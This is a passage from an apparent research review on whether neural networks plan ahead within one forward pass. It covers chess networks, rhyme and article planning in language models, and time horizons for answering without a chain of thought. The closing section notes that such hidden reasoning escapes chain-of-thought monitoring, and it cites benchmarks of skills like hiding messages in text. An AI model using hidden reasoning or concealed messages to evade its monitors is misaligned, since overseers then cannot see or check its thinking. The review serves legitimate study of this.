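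For large $\ell$, the patterns with the largest weights dominate, so vectors that represent the edges mainly through these patterns also reflect which vertices are many steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues find this geometry even in models trained only on single edges, and even when an associative memory would take no more space. In a simpler, two-layer model, they trace it to how training favours the strongest patterns, but why it also happens in transformers remains open.

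If the model chooses its first step this way, it has already learned during training which vertices belong together, and its forward pass only compares vectors, much like the Spectral Line Navigation that Cohen and colleagues proposed. This is not search in the sense of the first section. The method works for new goals in the memorised graph, but it would fail if the vertices were renumbered or the edges changed.

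A model can also produce valid routes most of the time from an inaccurate memorised map. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. With ordinary training, a model produced valid routes for 97% of new pairs of pickup and destination. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones, the share fell to 85%. Training with next-latent prediction raised these figures to 98.7% and 95%. Both models almost always chose legal turns on familiar kinds of routes, but maps reconstructed from their outputs still contained streets that do not exist.

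## Look-ahead in chess networks that make one pass per move

Chess networks are a less artificial test than the graph networks in the previous two sections, which researchers built in order to study, because their developers only wanted them to win games. A policy network receives a position and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. But the strength of a move often depends on later moves. For example, giving up a knight is a blunder unless it leads to an advantage. Conventional engines can calculate the moves that follow, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside the network.

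### The network and the search around it

Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Its network has a policy head, which gives the probabilities of moves, and a value head, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. During a game, a separate program runs the network repeatedly in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program follows moves from the current position, preferring those that the policy head rates highly or that have turned out well so far. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network on that position and uses the value to update its estimates for the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

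This search takes place outside the network, but it provides the policy head's training targets. The head learns to predict how often the search tried each move, and so to guess in one pass what hundreds of passes would find.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how much strength the search adds. They also trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on 15.3 billion move evaluations by the conventional engine Stockfish. The table shows ratings from a tournament between the programs and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each solved from start to finish.

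| Player | Computation per move | Rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy head | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | One pass per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | 400 search rounds | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds of search | 2935 | 100.0% |

The 566-point gap between the first and third rows means that Leela with search should score about 96% against its own policy head. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It evaluates each legal move in a separate pass, about 30 per turn, and no outside program looks beyond those moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorised answers cannot explain its score, though a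 large stock of rules of thumb still might.

To study what happens within a single pass, Jenner and colleagues analysed the policy head of a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues list this network, T82, as convolutional, apparently in error. The transformer has 64 positions, one for each square of the board, and every square can attend to every other. The position encoding already includes which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. If the network represents future moves in a similar way, information about them should be at the squares where those moves start and land.

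### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a puzzle is the solver's second. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a small network with 390,000 parameters gave each at most 10%. The small network also had to find the opponent's reply likely, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, including this one:

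```
1. White knight to g6, check
2. Black pawn takes the knight
3. White rook from d4 to h4, checkmate
```

The black king is on h8, and the pawn on h7 has to capture the knight. That takes the pawn off the h-file, the column in front of the king, so the rook can give mate from h4 on the third move. Without that move, White has only lost a knight.

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered the board on h6, between the rook's future square and the king, and substituted vectors from the altered board for one square in one layer at a time. In early layers, replacing the vector at h6 lowered the probability of the knight move the most. The effect was largest at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in late layers. This fits a computation in which the network detects what is on h6, computes at h4 how this affects the rook, and then moves the result to g6, where it uses the result to score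 the knight move.

The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Log odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the move's probability. Jenner and colleagues also patched the other squares, excluding the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. The largest effect among these 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

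This evidence supports the second of the five claims about planning in the first section, that later content causes the present output. It also supports the third, that the choice depends on several future steps, as far as the solver's next turn.

### Attention between present and future moves

Jenner and colleagues then patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head L12H12, in layer 12, had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the square of the first move to the square of the third, so that information could pass from the third move's square to the first's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

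Jenner and colleagues also identified 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. They selected the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's square. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do after it has moved.

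They also trained a probe to find the third move's square. The probe compares the vector at the first move's square with the vectors at all the other squares and picks the best match. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe is not simply computing the move from the board. This is strong evidence for the first claim, that later content can be decoded, but it does not show how the network found the move.

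In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the one link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Some of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

### Longer lines and second choices

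Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to type 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Attention head L12H12 matters most for this type. For type 123, where all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

In longer puzzles, the fifth move matters a lot in type 11223, where the opponent captures the solver's piece twice in a row, but hardly matters in type 11233, where the solver's fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. L12H12 can carry information back to the first move from the third, fifth or seventh, depending on where such a capture occurs, though type 12334 is an exception. The head is also more active when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, has a similar function in other positions.

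Cruz's evidence for the seventh move, the solver's fourth, is weak. Patching its square has a small effect, and the probe does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz also used a looser filter for these puzzles because there were too few of them. The results extend the third claim to the fifth move in some types of puzzle, but the claim remains doubtful for the seventh.

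Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle, so Cruz looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move also needed a clear continuation, and the squares in the two lines had to differ enough to tell the lines apart. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

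The network therefore works on two continuations in the same pass, which is part of the fourth claim, that the model compares alternatives. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so weakening one move automatically strengthens the others. The result would look the same if the network scored each line separately and never compared them before the final step. Cruz's results for L12H12 suggest separate scoring, since in these puzzles the head carries information back within each line and hardly at all between lines.

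### Solutions that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines which move the network would choose after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy head. In a tournament with each shortened network as a separate player, ratings rise slowly at first, reaching 1117 after layer 11, then steeply to 2268 for the full network.

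In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first in some middle layer but is not the network's final choice. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, more than a third as many as Leela solves under the same filters. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

With many layers to check, one could produce the correct move by luck, so the study repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could find it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The link in L12H12 also worked as before. Among puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer, cutting this one link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of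 cases.

The network therefore often finds the right continuation but plays a different move. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the last feedforward step must have displaced it. When the study ran Leela's own search on these positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the errors.

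The study attributes the override to a learned preference for safe play. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations in layer 13 against the preference for reducing threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the best setting gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With the same shift, however, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first in any layer, so the shift must do more than remove the override. It makes the network more aggressive in general, and aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles.

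These results strengthen the second and third claims, because the network looks ahead even when it doesn't use the result to choose its move. They count against the fifth, which requires that the procedure produce the network's answers. The test for the fourth claim is whether the network works on an option that it then rejects. The results come close to meeting it, but they don't show that the network examined the consequences of the quiet move it preferred.

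### A checkmate in one that depends on a distant pawn

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole computation in BT4, a newer Leela network, whereas the studies so far looked at squares and heads chosen in advance. They trained approximate replacements for every attention and feedforward part. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on a square at a time, and many respond to something a chess player can name. To explain a move, they suppress the active features one by one, keep those that change the move's probability most, and measure how these affect each other.

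They applied this to what appears to be the same knight sacrifice on g6. Features for the black pawn's control of g6 are active, and so is a group of features for a rook attack from h4. Attention features then carry information from h4 to g6, as the earlier patching experiments suggested.

In the case that Lin and colleagues study in most detail, the network fails to choose an immediate mate. White can mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The network does use the relevant facts about the position, since the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3% when Lin and colleagues made h7 look defended by a black rook.

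But when they removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence, much as in the forgotten puzzles. A program that checked whether the queen move is mate would get the same answer with or without the pawn. So in this position the network does not choose its move by looking even one move ahead, although it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

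Lin and colleagues also measured how much the network uses the same features for its top two moves. In randomly chosen positions, the overlap between the 100 most important features for each move averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. They describe this as parallel reasoning. Some separation is expected because the policy head reads each move from its own pair of squares. When the network was confident, features for one move also had little influence on those for the other. Like Cruz's experiments, these results are better evidence that the network scores candidate moves separately than that it compares them.

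### Look-ahead or recognised patterns

Cruz acknowledges that his methods cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Pattern matching could explain the g6 puzzle without any look-ahead. Many training positions have a king in the corner, a pawn in front of it, a knight that can check on g6 and a rook that can reach the h-file. The network could learn the whole arrangement as a sign that the knight move is good. Such a pattern would include h4 and h6, so patching those squares would change the output, and a probe could find h4.

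Filtering the puzzles with a small network does not rule this out, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and may simply know more patterns. The control with random weights does not rule it out either, because an untrained network has learned no patterns.

The network reuses the same parts in different situations, which is harder to explain if it learned only a list of separate patterns. L12H12 does the same work for the third and fifth moves, and the piece-movement heads apply to pieces that have not yet reached the squares in question. But the differences between types of puzzle and the effect of the g2 pawn would be surprising if the network used a general search procedure.

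Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move in one pass. They removed all training positions that can only arise when a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens. The network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones, so it can solve puzzles with sets of pieces it never saw in training.

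The network played poorly on more extreme boards. With 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. By a rough count, these boards allow around 70 legal moves, so choosing among them at random would do about as well. The score may understate how well the network played, because White is so far ahead that many moves win. Even so, a procedure that followed the rules of chess from move to move should cope with extra knights much better. Mészáros and colleagues tested only the network's moves, so it is unknown whether this transformer represents future moves as Leela does.

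The evidence suggests that Leela has reusable parts that trace a few kinds of forcing sequence, and that their results compete with general heuristics for judging positions. Nobody has reconstructed its complete procedure, as Saparov and colleagues did for path-merging in small networks trained on graph search. A sharper test would be to train a network on data without one kind of combination, then check whether it still finds that combination and whether the squares of later moves still affect its choice.

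### From selected puzzles to ordinary positions

The probe's 92% accuracy was measured on a narrow set of positions, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in general. Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of their puzzles, and the puzzles themselves come from rare moments when exactly one move keeps a decisive advantage. In an ordinary position, several moves may be about equally good and the opponent may have many sensible replies, so there may be no single third move for a probe to predict.

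The filters also make it impossible to estimate how often Leela uses look-ahead. They remove puzzles that the small network solves, although Leela may use look-ahead there too. They also remove puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so the results cannot show how often it looks ahead and still makes a mistake. Even among the selected puzzles, the effects vary widely around the average.

Solving long puzzles doesn't show how far ahead a network looks in one pass; that requires examining its internals. BT4 solves 97.0% of mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides' moves as Jenner and colleagues do, and Cruz could not trace look-ahead that far, even faintly, in the older network. But BT4 may not need to see the whole line, because the first move is often a check or a capture that looks strong anyway, and after each reply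 the network gets a new pass with a shorter line left to find.

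## Planned words in language models

Unlike a chess puzzle, ordinary text has no known solution, so researchers can only compare a model's activations with what it later writes. Much of that text is predictable even without a plan. For example, a story that opens beside a pond will probably mention a duck or a frog. A probe can learn this association and predict the animal from the opening, whether or not the model has already chosen one.

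### What a probe can read from a prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a model's whole answer from the vectors it computes while reading the prompt, before it starts writing. The properties included the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, and the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. The probes did better than chance on all six in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the story animal, accuracy was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

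Dong and colleagues say a model is planning whenever a probe on its activations can predict a feature of its upcoming response, such as the number of reasoning steps. By that standard, a probe that detects only how hard a math problem is would be evidence of a plan, because hard problems take more steps.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment and added an intervention. They gave models 1,000 story openings and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the last position of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the vectors at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these vectors determined the choice, the other animal should appear. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and usually the animal did not change.

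The rest of the prompt stayed in place, so the model could still work out a suitable animal from the opening. The experiment therefore shows that the last position does not determine the choice, but another position might. The text also gives little sign of preparation. One model introduced a fox as "small" and "curious", words that would suit almost any animal.

### Computed for later or useful by accident

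Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations may contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes information because later positions will need it, even if that information does not help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that helps most in predicting the next token also happens to be useful later.

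Ordinary training can produce both, because an error at one position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the prediction error at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position to improve its own prediction, and those with $j > i$ train it to improve later ones. Wu and colleagues remove the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training doesn't adjust the computation at those positions to help later ones. The resulting increase in error, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching improves predictions.

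They first tried this on an artificial task. Each position receives a random number $x_n$. Most positions only have to repeat their number, but a random few must give the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

over the ten numbers before them. A small network can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to do this. They did so even when only one position in a hundred required the sum, which gave each sine a 90% chance of never being needed. In that case their error, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26, was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10.

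In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that received its past vectors from the ordinary model and could devote all its computation to the next token. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later positions only slightly worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

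The myopia gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these experiments started with weights from ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from adapting to a new kind of training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for Google's Gemma 2 models. Linear predictors of tokens up to five positions ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features that help predict the next token. Such averages over ordinary text give little evidence about rare places where a plan would be especially useful, such as the end of a line of verse.

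Pre-caching also differs from planning. Evidence of planning has to show that a later word affects the words before it, but the sines do not affect any output until the model needs them. Conversely, a representation of "accountant" that makes a model write "an" helps with the very next token, so even myopic training could produce it.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such an effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of this line freely and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or chosen "rabbit" early and written towards it.

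To tell these apart, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's feedforward parts using 30 million features similar to those Lin and colleagues used to trace a chess network. For each prompt, they added correction terms for the transcoder's errors and held the attention weights at their original values. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They kept the strongest links, grouped similar features by hand and drew the result as an attribution graph.

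The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The same "rabbit" features were in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words before it also changed, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green" by suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature from another poem. This change had an effect only at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

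The 70% figure measures control over the last word, not how well the rest of the line leads up to it. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow leads naturally to the colour. In a poem about a bot, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing prepares the reader for the colour. The first example looks like the model wrote the line to reach "green", while the second could result from only forcing the word into the last place.

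An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot explain why the model attended to the line break. Interventions can also agree with a graph by construction, since they hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

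"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it describes the published examples as a biased sample of successes. It reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features or the model may not have planned. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

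### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied a similar method to five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Under their definition of latent planning, the representation of a later word has to cause the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that fits it (backward planning).

In the simplest test, a model chooses between "a" and "an" after an opening such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Of 458 such descriptions, 105 require "an". All five models did well when the answer was "a". The two smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

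When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the larger models produced the intended word in more than 80% of cases, and even the smaller ones often did, so the failures were not simply gaps in vocabulary. The smaller models lacked a reliable link from the word to its article.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is" and promoted features for saying "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying such features had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favour anyway.

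The link could still be trivial if the vector for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an" and so directly raised the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planned word seems to act largely through separate features for the article.

The threshold of 14 billion parameters applies only to this task. In another task, the model reads that some dogs leave and has to write "there is" or "there are" before the number that remain. The 8-billion-parameter model was already perfect at this, while smaller ones wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". This task also answers the objection that models might treat "an accountant" as a single long word instead of planning, since that is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". In a Spanish task, however, no model chose the article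 "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common tasks that most reduce training error.

### Finding the rhyme at the end

The Qwen-3 models showed little planning over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its feature graphs suggest that the rhyme usually has little effect on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the position cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. This is closer to improvisation than to the planning Claude 3.5 Haiku showed with "rabbit".

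Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and the words in between changed too. To test whether the changed words prepared the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the changed line, then asked the model to complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both. The injected features therefore influenced the later word, but the model did not write a line that suited that word better.

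Some graphs did show planning over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in children's stories, larger models more often produced a phrase that suited the word. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had a context adapted to fit it.

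Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?* (not the 2024 paper of the same name on conventional planners), reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They did not need a transcoder. For two groups of prompts, such as first lines that end in "-ing" and "-ight", they average the activations at one position and compute a steering vector

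$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}).$$

They then add $s$ at that position in a new prompt. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line prepare its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. If "bathed in a golden" leads towards "light", the model should often produce the same rhyme without seeing the first line. All models did so more often than chance, and lines steered towards a new rhyme led to it about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

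Maar and colleagues compare the result with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the new line suits the new rhyme better than the old line did. The second test is stricter, but steering continues while the model completes the line, which could hide a weak effect.

The first test has a different problem, because a steering vector may encode a topic as well as a sound. Many common words in "-ight", such as "light", "night" and "bright", have related meanings. A line about light will often end in "light" even if the model didn't plan that word. Repeating the experiment with first lines that share a sound but have unrelated meanings would help separate the effect of sound from the effect of topic.

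The results on articles are easier to reconcile. Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by steering them towards a different answer. This fits the finding that boosting planning features helps even Qwen-3 models that usually get the article wrong. In a small model, the planned noun can influence the article, but too weakly to overcome the model's bias towards "a".

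### Where the rhyme is stored

Claude 3.5 Haiku held its candidate words at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested whether 14 open models do the same. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. This advantage generally grew with model size, and in Gemma 3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The models therefore hold more information than usual about later words at the end of a line of verse.

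Ma and Rui point out that this information could be there only because the line break attends to the rhyme word, even if no later computation uses it. So they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the prompt the vectors came from.

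| Model | Vectors copied at the rhyme word | Vectors copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only exception among the 14 models. In its early layers, the rhyme depends on the vector at the rhyme word. Around layer 30, it starts to depend on the vector at the line break instead. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Changing one head at a time had no measurable effect, but changing all five together to carry the other rhyme had 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer.

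Each percentage in the table comes from 100 completions but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap between 67% and at most 7% is large, and steering experiments with more data showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, the latter of which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone does not explain the difference, since a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model does not.

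Where a model stores the rhyme does not by itself show whether it plans. A model could store a sound at the line break and use it only to choose the last word. Another could read the rhyme word directly in every pass and use it to choose each word of the line. Ma and Rui measured changes in the rhyme but not in the words that lead up to it. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence that Gemma 3 27B writes towards a rhyme, because lines steered at the line break did about as well in their completion test as lines steered at the rhyme word. Topic may have influenced this result too.

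They also examined how Gemma 2 9B uses the stored rhyme. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four couplets, replacing these two heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect that steering had on the word where the two versions of the line first differ. This would fit a model that prepares for the rhyme in the last few words of the line, as in "bathed in a golden light", rather than from the start.

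### One target or several routes

The first section lists five claims about planning. The weakest is that later content can be decoded, and it holds for many of these models. The second is that later content causes the present output. The evidence for this is strongest for "like" before "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and "an" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B.

The third claim requires the choice to depend on several future steps. The choice of "like" depends on "rabbit", which comes three words later. But there is no evidence that the model had also computed "a" and "starving" when it wrote "like". It may have represented only the target word and a general way to introduce it. The chess evidence is stronger on this point because it concerns a specific move after the opponent's reply.

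Lindsey and colleagues take the fact that "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time as a sign that the model considers several alternatives, which would support the fourth claim. However, both words would also become active in a model that only retrieves rhymes for "grab it" and follows the more active one. To compare the words, the model would have to work out something about the line each word requires and use the results to choose.

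The evidence is mixed for the fifth claim, that one procedure works on new instances. The injections in 25 poems suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar mechanism across many couplets. But in Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model chooses an article.

Writing towards a word is also easier than finding a path through an unfamiliar graph. Associations from training can supply "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and as an animal that goes with carrots, and "like a" as a way to introduce it. Many different lines can end in "rabbit", so an ordinary first word seldom rules it out. The model can also reread the target in each pass and adjust the rest of the line. In a path-star graph, by contrast, only one first step works, and the model has to trace edges it has just read. Success with rhymes is therefore consistent with the short limits on learned path-finding.

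An experiment to test whether a model compares alternative endings would need a case in which the more obvious word fails for a reason that appears only later in the line. For example, the prompt could list the words allowed in the second line, chosen so that the model could complete only a line ending in "rabbit". Replacing one listed word needed near the end would leave only a line ending in "habit". Many such pairs, with varied lists, would be needed so that the model could not rely on a stored association between a listed word and an ending. If the start of the line changed with each replacement, the model's first words would depend on whether it could complete the line.

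That would still not show that the model compares the two options, because it might find the one workable line without evaluating the other. Researchers would also have to find a representation of whether the rejected line can be completed. They could replace only this representation with its counterpart from the paired prompt, in which that line works, leaving the representations of the two words unchanged. If the model then sometimes switched to the other word and began the line differently, its choice would depend on what it had computed about the rejected option. None of the studies above includes such a test.

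Training methods could affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing puts little pressure on models to plan, because a model that would have written "a" still receives the correct "an" as input. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own outputs, including mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

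## How much current models reason without writing it down, and whether long plans must be written

The rhyme experiments show how a model can prepare for a word a few positions ahead, but not how hard a problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning. To measure that, researchers make models answer immediately and look at how long people take to solve the problems the models still get right. Anyone monitoring a model through its chain of thought would miss this kind of reasoning.

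### About three minutes of human work

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given probability, such as 50%. Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff apply this measure to models without a chain of thought in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt. With colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026).

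The 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning before they answered. The headline results use only tasks with very short answers, because a model can reason inside a longer answer, for example in the comments of a program.

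Ward and colleagues define a question's human time as the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had this data, and they ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for estimates. As a second measure of difficulty, they had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. They dropped questions it never solved.

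For each model, they then fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln t + b)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $a$ is negative, so that success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days when measured in minutes (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days) and every 437 days when measured in tokens (341 to 571).

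These estimates are rough. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, and few of the short-answer tasks take people more than half an hour, so there is little evidence about the upper end. Fitting only the questions with measured human times hardly changes the doubling time (349 days) but widens its interval to between 166 and 1,883 days. Ward and colleagues point out that forced short answers may be unfamiliar to reasoning models, which would make the estimated horizons too low.

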